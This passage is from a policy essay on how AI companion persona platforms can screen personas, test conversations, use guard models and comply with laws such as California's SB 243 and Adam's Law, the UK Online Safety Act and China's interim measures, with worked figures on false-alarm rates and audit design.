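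Leaving gender and race out of the classifier's inputs helps reduce bias, but names and job titles can still reveal them. The platform can test for remaining bias by copying a few thousand persona cards, changing only the persona's gender or race, and comparing the flags. If the flags differ, the classifier needs more work.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose creators submit one million new personas, which on Character.AI would take only a few days. If 1% break the rules, and a classifier catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones, the result is:

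| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| In breach | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmless | 990,000 | 49,500 | 940,500 |

Only 8,000 of the 57,500 flags (14%) are correct. The classifier isn't especially bad, but harmless personas outnumber harmful ones by 99 to one, so a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. Its F1-score is 0.24 here but would be 0.86 on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless personas. A vendor's F1-score is therefore of little use for predicting how accurate the flags in a moderator's queue will be, unless the test set has a realistic mix.

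The assumed 1% is probably not too low for violations visible on the card. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) examined 1,000 custom GPTs by hand and found eight that broke OpenAI's policies. The larger survey by Shen and colleagues put the share at about 0.3%. At 0.3%, fewer than 5% of the flags would be correct.

If staff spent five minutes on each of the 57,500 flags, they would need about 4,800 hours, or 600 eight-hour shifts. Automatic rejection would save that work but wrongly block 49,500 personas.

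### Consent from real people

When a card depicts a real person, the platform also has to find out whether that person agrees. Software can look for the names of public figures and for photographs of faces. The platform can then ask the creator to choose one of a few answers about the person: "this is me", "I have permission", "this is a parody" or "this person is fictional". If the creator claims permission, the platform can send the person a link to confirm it. If the creator claims to be the person, the platform can compare a short live video of the creator with the picture.

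These checks add delay and require sensitive data. A leaked face scan or identity document can do lasting harm, so the platform should delete the video after the check and keep only the result. It should also record what the person agreed to. A singer who allows a persona to discuss her albums hasn't agreed to a sexual one, and she should be able to withdraw her permission later.

Consent checks are weakest for private people. No list contains every pupil whom a classmate might mock, and a drawing with a first name gives software little to match. A creator can also falsely tick "this person is fictional". If the person is dead, the platform would have to ask a close relative, which might have stopped the persona of Jennifer Crecente before anyone saw it. But political parody would hardly survive if politicians had to approve it.

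### Test conversations before listing

A platform can also talk to a persona before publishing it. This tests the effect of the hidden definition as well as the visible card.

*The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai screened personas before publication when they were little more than a name, a picture and keywords such as "bubbly". The company fed thousands of logged conversations into each new persona, ran a safety classifier over a sample of its replies and discarded personas that the classifier rated insufficiently safe. It gave no error rates. As evidence of improvement, it reported a fall in the share of sexual, violent or otherwise forbidden words in users' chats, but that measure would miss harmful replies that contain none of those words, such as one that politely encourages someone to starve.

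The method also takes a lot of computing power at scale. With 200,000 new personas a day and 1,000 replies from each, a platform would have to generate 200 million replies daily before any visitor used the personas.

In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) used far fewer questions. They searched OpenAI's store for romantic, cybersecurity and academic GPTs and tested 782 of them. For each one, GPT-4o wrote five direct requests that fitted the GPT's description but invited it to break a rule, and then judged the answers. A GPT failed if even one of its answers broke a rule.

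By that standard, 58.7% failed, including 98.0% of the romantic GPTs, about two-thirds of the academic ones and 7.4% of the cybersecurity ones. The researchers searched for words such as "girlfriend" and "homework", so the 58.7% isn't an estimate for the whole store. The romantic figure also reflects OpenAI's ban on GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, which many persona platforms allow.

Rodriguez and colleagues then put the same requests to GPT-4 without the custom instructions, and could compare the results for 688 of the GPTs. The custom GPT and plain GPT-4 received the same verdict in 93% of cases. Of these custom GPTs, 382 failed, and plain GPT-4 also failed in 348 of those cases. If all 382 had been removed, users could still have reproduced about nine-tenths of these failures with the ordinary chatbot.

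The automated part of each test cost about 1.3 cents, excluding the GPTs' own replies, compared with about $1.25 in wages for a five-minute human review. But because one bad answer fails a persona, each added question makes it more likely that a harmless persona will fail by mistake. If the judge wrongly flags 2.5% of harmless answers, a harmless persona has a 12% chance of failing a five-question test (1 − 0.975^5) and a 72% chance of failing a 50-question test. A platform that asks more questions should repeat any failed one before acting on it.

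The judge's accuracy is uncertain. It scored 0.975 against human labels, but on only 40 answers to direct requests. When the requests used fiction or role-play, the human reviewers barely agreed, so the researchers left those requests out of the main test. Persona platforms can't leave out role-play, because it is most of what their users do.

Short tests also miss harm that develops later. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had one model play a user and ten others play companions in 1,300 invented situations. The companions behaved unsafely in 9.8% of one-turn conversations and 28.1% of seven-turn ones. The first reply was already unsafe in only 16% of the unsafe seven-turn conversations. In a smaller trial, the unsafe share ranged from 5% to 19% depending on which model played the user, so a platform could make its personas look safe by choosing a test model that puts little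 pressure on them.

Creating realistic simulated users also takes expert work. Juneja and Lomidze had three language models draft descriptions of their simulated users, and a clinical psychologist chose the most suitable. A platform can reuse such descriptions for every new persona, so it doesn't have to repeat this work each time.

Test conversations are a useful second stage for flagged cards. Suppose the platform tests the 57,500 personas flagged in the earlier example, and the tests confirm 90% of the real breaches and wrongly confirm 10% of the harmless personas. Staff then receive 7,200 correct flags and 4,950 false ones, so 59% of their cases are real. The two stages together miss 2,800 breaches, compared with 2,000 for the classifier alone. These figures assume that the stages make unrelated mistakes. If both stages wrongly flag the same harmless personas, such as a gloomy villain,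 more false alarms would reach staff.

### Human review once a persona is popular

Staff could also review only the busiest personas, since 1.6% of them drew over 80% of interactions in Lee and Joseph's data. If flagged personas are as likely as others to become popular, a review limited to that busy group looks like this for each million new personas:

| What staff review | Personas | In breach | Hours at five minutes each |
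|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 57,500 | 8,000 | 4,792 |
| Flags confirmed by test conversations | 12,150 | 7,200 | 1,013 |
| Flags in the busiest 1.6% | 920 | 128 | 77 |
| The whole busiest 1.6%, flagged or not | 16,000 | 160 | 1,333 |

Reviewing 920 flags finds very few of the harmful personas, but those few probably account for most of the chats with the harmful personas the classifier caught. Reviewing every persona in the busy group takes 17 times as long and finds only 32 more harmful ones. This could still be worthwhile, because the classifier missed those 32 and each may have a very large audience.

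The number of interactions that triggers a review has to be high. Kieserman and colleagues collected 5.76 million Character.AI personas with a median of 733 interactions, so a threshold at that level would send half of them to review. Their sample of the most popular personas had a median of 28.8 million interactions.

A reach threshold misses personas that do harm without a large audience, such as the persona of Jennifer Crecente. It also acts late, because review starts only after enough people have used the persona to reach it. Creators can try to stay under the threshold by splitting visitors between several copies. Public counters can also mislead, since a rival could inflate one to trigger a review, and *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* identified two suspected cases of manipulated rankings. Counting distinct accounts would make inflation harder, and adding up the traffic of near-identical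 cards would make splitting less effective.

Approval shouldn't be permanent, because a creator could get a harmless card approved and then rewrite its definition. The platform should repeat the automated checks after every edit and send major changes to a popular persona back to staff for review.

### Safeguards inside the conversation

None of these checks changes the model that writes the replies. *CompanionSafe* indicates how much the model matters. It tested ten models in the same 1,300 situations with the same character descriptions. After seven turns, GPT-5.6 Luna had behaved unsafely in 5.4% of conversations and Qwen3-32B in 57.9%. A platform using a model like Qwen3-32B would probably prevent more harm by replacing it than by screening cards.

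A safer model may cost more to run, and some users will dislike the change. Users already disagree about the present limits. In the Reddit posts that Kieserman and colleagues studied, some complained that personas became too sexual or violent, while many thought they weren't sexual or violent enough. The definition of harm also matters. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 27% of the tests for "infidelity", in which a romantic companion shows love or desire for someone else, but many readers would consider that part of a plot rather than a harm.

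The platform can also add a guard model, which reads the conversation and checks each new reply before the user sees it. If the guard flags a problem, the software can generate another reply. It can also step out of the role and offer help, as it should when a user seems to be in a real suicidal crisis. The guard has to reread the growing conversation at every turn, which costs money and slows the chat.

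The team behind *CompanionSafe* built such a guard, CompanionGuard, by training an existing model on conversations that had gone wrong. The training took about half an hour on eight powerful chips. Its published scores, and those of GPT-5.6 Luna doing the same job, imply these results on the test set:

| Guard | Caught, out of 528 unsafe replies | Wrongly flagged, out of 329 safe replies | F1-score |
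|---|---|---|---|
| CompanionGuard | 390 (74%) | 89 (27%) | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 498 (94%) | 241 (73%) | 0.79 |

The F1-scores are almost the same, but GPT-5.6 Luna would interrupt nearly three times as many harmless replies. F1 doesn't count the harmless items a system correctly leaves alone, so a platform should also ask for the false-alarm rate. Both systems' false-alarm rates would probably be lower in ordinary chats, because many of the safe examples came from just before a conversation went wrong. But CompanionGuard missed more harm or raised more false alarms on real conversations from two other collections, where its F1-score fell to 0.59 and 0.42.

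*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,123 Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. Individual models wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of the 465 harmless conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 9% and GPT-5.4 flagged 26%. The model with the 3% rate, a small version of Qwen3, put only 53% of all the conversations in the right category.

Role-play caused some of the false alarms. In one harmless scene, a man drags the user's character away while Replika's character escapes from a panicking crowd. Some models labelled this scene physical aggression. Manipulation was the hardest harm to identify. For every model, more than a fifth of the conversations it labelled manipulative belonged in another category.

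The false-alarm rates are higher than a platform would see across all its chats. Ren and colleagues kept only conversations that at least four of six screening models flagged as unsafe, so the harmless ones were unusually easy for software to misclassify. A single human annotator also chose the final labels after seeing the models' answers, which may have biased the results in the models' favour.

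Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms on a large platform. Chai had about two million conversations a day in 2023. If 1% of them were harmful and a guard wrongly flagged 9% of the rest, it would raise about 178,000 false alarms daily. No team could read them all, so the software's first response has to be mild enough that frequent mistakes do little harm, such as rewriting a single reply. Banning a user or contacting a parent is more serious and should require repeated warnings and a person's judgment.

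### The privacy cost of reading chats

Creators choose to publish their cards, but a chat may contain a user's sexual fantasies, details of an illness or an account of abuse. An automated guard has to process all of it. When the guard flags a conversation for staff review, a stranger reads it too, and most flagged conversations will be harmless if the false-alarm rate is like the ones above.

According to Lu and colleagues, in 2023 Chai stored all conversations, periodically reviewed some of them and used them to retrain its model. It could also use one user's words to test thousands of new personas made by strangers. Testing personas on invented conversations, like those in *CompanionSafe*, avoids using real users' words but may miss some of the ways real people talk.

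A guard can check a reply and then discard its working copy, keeping a short excerpt only when it finds something serious. Staff should need a report or a severe warning before opening a chat, and the system should record who opened it. Users will still want their chat histories, but keeping them doesn't require a separate file of risk scores on every user, which a company may later try to sell.

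## Which proactive duties to require, and how to check them

A platform that adopts checks voluntarily can drop them when money runs short or a new owner takes over. The state attorneys general feared this would happen in Character.AI's bankruptcy. Several governments already require some precautions, but most of their rules cover what a chatbot tells its users, especially children, and very few cover the persona card.

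### Laws on what companions say

California has the most detailed rules. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who offers Californians a "companion chatbot", meaning an AI system that gives human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Most personas fit this definition. The operator must have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law has no size threshold, so it covers even one-person sites. It puts no duties on the people who write personas. An injured user can sue for $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, whichever is larger.

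From July 2027 operators must also report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. A low number could mean that a platform has few suicidal users or that its software misses most of them. An earlier draft required regular outside audits, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law left them out.

A second law, Adam's Law (reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026), followed within a year. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it with other bills on children's internet use (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). From 1 July 2027, a platform that allows children must assess the risks to them before it launches a new or substantially changed chatbot, then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. One assessment can cover a set of comparable chatbots,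 so a platform probably won't need a separate one for each persona.

Adam's Law also bars chatbots from doing certain things with a child, such as encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest, trying to diagnose an illness or claiming to be human. Children get at most an hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. People outside the chat must have a way to report an incident, which would help a parent who finds a disturbing conversation on a child's phone. Penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue for breaches of most of the safety rules.

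These duties are weaker for persona platforms than they look. A platform that bars children only has to determine users' ages and publish how it does so. Outside audits begin in 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Most specialist persona companies probably earn far less than that, since the winning bid for Character.AI's platform was worth only about $32 million.

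Adam's Law deletes the parts of SB 243 that protect known minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so these protections appear to end six months before most of the new ones begin. The suicide protocol stays in force throughout, for users of all ages.

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *State companion bot laws*. The New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025) lists it as Article 47 of the General Business Law. The law also requires a suicide protocol and regular reminders that the companion isn't human, and it has no exemption for small companies. But it covers only systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a personal dialogue, so a persona written for a short detective story might fall outside it.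 The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Neither New York nor California appears to have won a judgment under its companion law so far.

In Australia, trade associations wrote the industry codes and the regulator, eSafety, enforces them, according to AEI's *Australian regulator takes aim at chatbots*. The rules for AI companions took effect in March 2026 and require age checks where a chatbot can produce sexual or self-harm material. The duties depend on a service's type and risk, so small services are not generally exempt. A breach can cost up to A$49.5 million.

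In October 2025 eSafety also ordered Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi to explain how they protected children. Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Character Technologies* (2026) reports that by the following March, Character.AI had introduced age checks, restricted open-ended chat and begun analysing the sentiment of conversations. The company was also under pressure from American lawsuits, so these changes can't be attributed to the notice alone.

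China requires providers of human-like AI services to assess a service's safety and report to the provincial internet authority before launch. They must do so again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins. These duties come from the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. Five government agencies issued the measures jointly, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The assessment covers the whole service, so it doesn't amount to approval of each persona. Providers are liable if they don't comply, Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

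### Laws on the whole service

The UK's Online Safety Act requires services to produce a written assessment of the risk of illegal content. Services that children are likely to use must also assess the risks to them. Ofcom's codes describe measures that count as compliance, though a company may choose others that are equally effective. Ofcom considers shared personas to be user content, so the Act would apply to persona platforms of any size with enough links to the UK, although some measures in the codes apply only to large or risky services.

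Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In November 2025 it fined Itai Tech, a small AI business that ran a site for making fake nudes, £50,000 for lacking age checks.

The European Union's Digital Services Act reserves its strictest duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must look for "systemic risks" every year, such as harm to children or to fundamental rights, then reduce them and pay for an independent audit. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The duties cover Facebook and Instagram, where Meta hosted the unauthorised celebrity personas, but not Character.AI, which had about 20 million monthly users worldwide, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed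 the risks of adding the chatbot Grok, which is the closest test so far of how these duties apply to a chatbot.

### Laws on real people's identities

The clearest duty to check content before publication comes from a case about a false ad on a Romanian marketplace that presented a woman as offering sexual services. The site removed the ad quickly after she complained, but other websites had already copied it, according to GALA.

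In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), known as *Russmedia*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a marketplace must identify ads containing sensitive personal data before it publishes them, and verify that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, sensitive data includes information about health, religion, political opinions and sex life. E+H points out that a false claim about someone's sex life also counts.

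The duty falls only on a host that helps to determine how and why the data appears, for instance by organising publication or reserving broad rights to reuse what people post. Lewis Silkin's *When an ad reveals too much* (2025) adds that the duty applies only if the host knows, or ought to know, that users are liable to post such ads, and that the GDPR allows some legal grounds other than consent. The GDPR does not exempt small companies from the duty. National data protection authorities and courts enforce it.

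The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give people a federal right over realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. The committee sent it to the full Senate six days later, but the bill creates no duties unless Congress passes it.

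Even then it would largely repeat notice and takedown. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, explains that a platform would be liable for hosting a replica of someone if it knew they hadn't authorised it. The bill would probably cover a persona with a singer's cloned voice, but probably not one that imitates the singer only in text, beside an ordinary photograph.

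| Measure | What triggers it | Small persona platforms | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Offering companion chatbots in the state | Covered | In force; injured users can sue |
| California's Adam's Law | The same, but most duties apply only if children may use the service | Covered, but exempt from audits until 2032 | Main duties start in July 2027 |
| New York's companion law | Offering companions with memory and personal dialogue | Covered | In force; attorney general enforces |
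| UK Online Safety Act | Sharing user content, with links to Britain | Covered | In force; Ofcom has fined small firms |
| Australian codes | Type and risk of service | Covered | In force; eSafety enforces |
| EU systemic-risk duties | 45 million monthly EU users | Not covered | In force |
| *Russmedia* | Helping to determine how sensitive data appears | Probably covered | Binding on EU courts; untested on personas |
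| China's interim measures | Launch, then growth in users | Covered | In force since July 2026 |
| NO FAKES bill | Knowledge of an unauthorised replica | Covered if it passes | Bill before the Senate |

### How companies approve personas

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to describe their companion chatbots. Its questions included how they "develop and approve characters" and how they make money from users' engagement. The second question matters because a company that profits from long conversations has a reason to approve personas that prolong them.

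Commissioner Melissa Holyoak wrote that the study would also cover which characters were most popular in each age group and how common sexual conversations were. Together, the answers would show whether the personas children use most are also the most likely to become sexual. No public test can measure this, because only the companies hold the data.

The FTC issued the orders under a power meant for broad studies rather than law enforcement, so they don't accuse anyone. The agency doesn't appear to have published any findings since. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) describes a later investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, which has no stated connection to these orders.

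### A different duty for each harm

No single duty suits every kind of persona. A consent check does nothing for a suicidal user, and a filter that interrupts talk of self-harm does nothing for a murdered girl's father. This is a workable division:

| Harm | Main duty | Who is responsible | Safeguard against over-removal | What an auditor could measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of real people | Consent before publication for sexual personas and private people; fast removal on proof of identity for the rest | Platform | Staff review of name matches; exceptions for namesakes and parody | Discovery time for planted personas; share of lawful namesakes blocked |
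| Copyright, including disputes over satire | Notice plus appeal | Owner finds the persona; platform decides | No strike during an appeal | Share of sampled removals that were wrong; share of appeals upheld; time to restore |
| Sexual chats with minors; encouragement of self-harm | Conversation-level safeguards and age limits | Platform | Rewrite a reply before closing a chat; keep fictional villains | Harm rate on test accounts; interruptions of harmless fiction |
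| False professional credentials | Ban on sincere claims to hold a licence | Platform for replies; creator for the card | Keep fictional professionals | Share of personas that claim a licence when a user asks seriously |

### Real people: consent and a quick remedy

*Russmedia* is the best legal support for requiring consent first. A persona platform organises its catalogue, chooses which cards to promote and usually takes broad rights over what creators write. If it allows sexual personas, it ought to know that some creators will base them on real women. A card that turns a named classmate into a sexual partner contains data about her sex life, even though everything in it is invented.

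A court might not extend the ruling from advertisements to personas. The platform's best argument against extending it is that readers take an ad as a statement of fact and a persona as make-believe. That argument would be much stronger for an obvious parody of a celebrity than for the persona of the classmate, who suffers because people recognise her, whether or not they believe the story.

The GDPR doesn't cover the dead, so *Russmedia* would not have helped Jennifer Crecente's family. Consent checks also miss private people whom the software can't recognise. Both groups need a quick remedy that doesn't depend on copyright. The person, or a close relative of someone who has died, would prove their identity once. The platform would then search every card for the name and face, hide likely matches the same day and have staff decide on each. It would also keep checking new cards without requiring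 another application.

The consent duty should cover sexual personas of any real person, but other personas only when they imitate a private individual, so that there is room for political satire. A politician could still use the quick remedy against a persona falsely presented as official. *Russmedia* is compatible with this division because the GDPR treats opinions that a politician has plainly made public differently from secrets about someone's private life.

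### Copyright and satire: notice plus appeal

Notice and takedown works best for copyright, because studios can search for their own characters. A compulsory filter would add little to those searches and would remove parodies along with copies.

The creator needs a usable appeal, and the NO FAKES bill shows how hard that is to write into law. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) explains that earlier versions gave users no formal way to contest a removal, which open-internet groups criticised. The 2026 version adds a counter-notice. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the platform would restore the material if the complainant didn't sue within 14 days. But anyone who knowingly sent a false counter-notice would risk a penalty of at least $25,000. Honest mistakes are protected, but the penalty may still deter a teenager who wrote a parody for fun from appealing.

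Cogent Strategies reports that three senators on the committee, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, raised free-speech concerns about the bill, even though the vote was unanimous. The bill excludes parody, news and criticism, but a moderator still has to recognise them. A platform could reduce the danger to free speech by letting creators appeal under its own rules first, at no legal risk, and keeping the formal counter-notice for disputes likely to reach court.

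### Sexual content and self-harm: safeguards in the chat

For sexual chats with minors and encouragement of self-harm, the duty has to fall on the company that runs the model, because the creator can't see the chat and the user may not want to report it. It is harder to decide how strict the legal standard should be.

California considered a very strict proactive duty in 2025. *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (California Legislature, 2025) would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were "foreseeably capable" of harm such as encouraging suicide. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill as too broad. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes the veto as a victory for the industry groups that had lobbied against the bill.

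The industry's objection to the bill's wording had merit. Any language model is foreseeably capable of giving at least one terrible reply, so a court could have read the bill as a complete ban on chatbots for minors. A better standard would limit how often a model gives such replies in a fixed test. Regulators could tighten the limit as models improve, and companies would know before launch whether they complied.

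California's existing rule, SB 243, has the opposite weakness, because a company can comply with much of it by having a protocol. The law was probably in force when Liao and colleagues found that Character.AI's personas and Replika rarely referred users with suicidal thoughts to crisis help. They may not have tested from California, so the result doesn't prove a violation. But it suggests that a regulator should ask for the protocol and for how often the chatbots refer such users to crisis help in tests.

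The free-speech objection is strongest here, because these rules govern what a company's software may write. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that required online companies to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material. The risk assessments in Adam's Law look similar, so they are likely to face the same challenge.

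California can answer that the earlier assessments made companies judge other people's speech, whereas Adam's Law concerns the output of the company's own product. Judge Conway's preliminary ruling in *Garcia* offers some support for this argument, but no higher court has endorsed it. The law's narrower rules should be easier to defend, because stopping a product from urging a child towards suicide serves a stronger interest than stopping it from "using excessive praise or flattery", which the law also covers. If a court strikes down the rule on flattery, a severability clause should keep the others in force.

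Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that lawmakers are copying age verification, content restrictions and bans from social media, where they didn't work. He would instead rely on parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. He also warns against cutting children off from useful tools.

Under Adam's Law, the phone's operating system or app store sends the persona site an age bracket, so the site doesn't need to collect passports. But the bracket is based on the age someone entered when setting up the account, so a child with their own device can lie. An operator that doesn't want to check ages can instead give every user the protections meant for children, which would suit a homework tutor but not a site for adult romance.

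Ambrose is right that an age limit is not enough on its own. If a child gets past it, the platform may treat them as an adult and remove the protections they need. So when a user on an adult account says they are 13, the model should end any sexual role-play and flag the account for the company to check. Parental controls help least when a child uses the service secretly.

### False professional credentials

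A ban on false credentials is easier to write than a ban on harmful advice. Since January 2026, California law has barred AI systems from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Adam's Law goes further for children by forbidding a chatbot to diagnose or treat them unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device.

The platform should be responsible for claims in the model's chat replies, and the creator for a false licence number on the persona's card. A persona called "Doctor of psychiatry" can remain as fiction. But when a user seriously asks whether it has a licence, the platform must make clear that the persona is software and has no licence. The same rule should apply to personas presented as lawyers or financial advisers.

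Requiring a persona who plays a surgeon in a hospital drama to deny being one every few minutes would spoil the story. The rule should therefore apply only when the user seems to want a real answer, for example when they ask whether to stop taking their own medicine. The software will sometimes guess wrong, but an unnecessary disclaimer in a story does far less harm than a false claim of medical expertise. The rule also carries less free-speech risk than most content rules, because American courts have long allowed governments to punish people who deceive customers about their qualifications.

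### Testing results instead of paperwork

Compliance can easily become a checklist, and a company could produce excellent documents for a dangerous product. Under Adam's Law, an auditor reports whether the company has "established and adhered to policies and practices". The auditor must also describe the tests the company ran on its own safeguards, but doesn't have to run new ones. The company chooses and pays the auditor, although it can't make payment depend on the result. The public sees only a high-level summary.

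An auditor can find that out by running independent tests. To measure harm rates, the auditor would open ordinary accounts for simulated users of different ages and talk to personas, half from the most used part of the catalogue and half chosen at random from the rest. The auditor would also run each scenario on a plain card, to check whether harm comes from the persona or the underlying model.

A few hundred conversations can be enough. If 40 of 400 conversations turn harmful, the measured rate is 10%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. If none of 300 turns harmful, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. These figures assume that the conversations are independent, so the auditor should use many personas rather than talk to one 300 times. The scenarios must be new each year, or companies will train their models to pass the old ones.

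A low harm rate alone proves little, because a chatbot that refuses everything would have a harm rate of zero. The auditor should also run an equal number of harmless but dark scenes, such as a murder mystery or a quarrel between pirates, and count how many the platform interrupts. A regulator could set limits on both the harm rate and the interruption rate.

An auditor can measure discovery time by planting persona cards that break the rules and recording how long the platform takes to find them. The cards could, for instance, imitate adult volunteers who have agreed to it. The platform would need to keep the cards out of public view once its checks had run, and nobody should plant illegal sexual material. Suppose the platform finds 40 of 100 planted cards within 30 days, after five days on average, and misses the other 60. A company that counted only the cards it found would report an average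 of five days, even though the median for all 100 cards is more than 30 days.

Appeal results are just as easy to misread. If a platform removes 10,000 personas, 500 creators appeal and 200 win, the company could say that only 2% of its removals were wrong. But an auditor who rechecks a random sample of the 9,500 removals nobody appealed might find that 10% of those were also mistakes, suggesting about 950 more. Appeals would then have corrected only 17% of about 1,150 wrongful removals.

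### Small hosts and users who leave

Companies would have to pay for these tests and for lawyers in every state. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) records the industry's objection that the costs would fall disproportionately on startups. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and fears that a patchwork of state laws would be expensive to follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) notes that SB 243's right to sue has drawn attention because the claims could be large. At $1,000 per violation, a thousand injured users could claim at least $1 million in total, which might close a small site.

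Character.AI's bankruptcy gives this objection some support. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". But some of those legal costs came from the harm that proactive duties are meant to prevent, so operating without safeguards also costs money. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) mentions several lawsuits by families whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform.

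Small hosts should not be fully exempt, because that could free a site like Chub AI from any duty to look for sexualised minors in its catalogue. Every host should have to follow the rules on child sexual material, suicide and false credentials from its first day, but the work of proving compliance can grow with the audience. China's second assessment at 100,000 monthly users is a more useful model than the EU or California thresholds. The EU's threshold of 45 million monthly users leaves out specialist persona platforms, and California's threshold of $500 million in revenue will probably leave out most of them until 2032.

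Testing can also be cheap for a small company. At the wage Rodriguez and colleagues used, five minutes of human review for each of 600 test conversations would cost about $750. Writing good scenarios costs much more, so regulators could commission a shared set and release part of it, keeping the rest secret for audits. Consent checks are harder to make cheap, but a small host that can't afford them could refuse to host sexual personas of real people.

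The last objection is that users will leave for services that ignore the rules. Some will, as Hotfile's uploaders did, and others will run persona cards on their own computers. Strict limits on adult fiction would give people with harmless tastes a reason to leave too.

That argument supports keeping the duties narrow, but not dropping them, because the people most at risk aren't always looking for danger. The 13-year-old in the ParentsTogether test was talking to a *Star Wars* heroine, and few children in that position would install a language model at home to get more harmful advice. Regulators can also reach some of the services users move to by asking app stores and payment companies to drop those that repeatedly ignore orders. Before deciding that a duty works, they should measure this movement too, since harm on regulated platforms could fall while traffic to an unmoderated site doubles.
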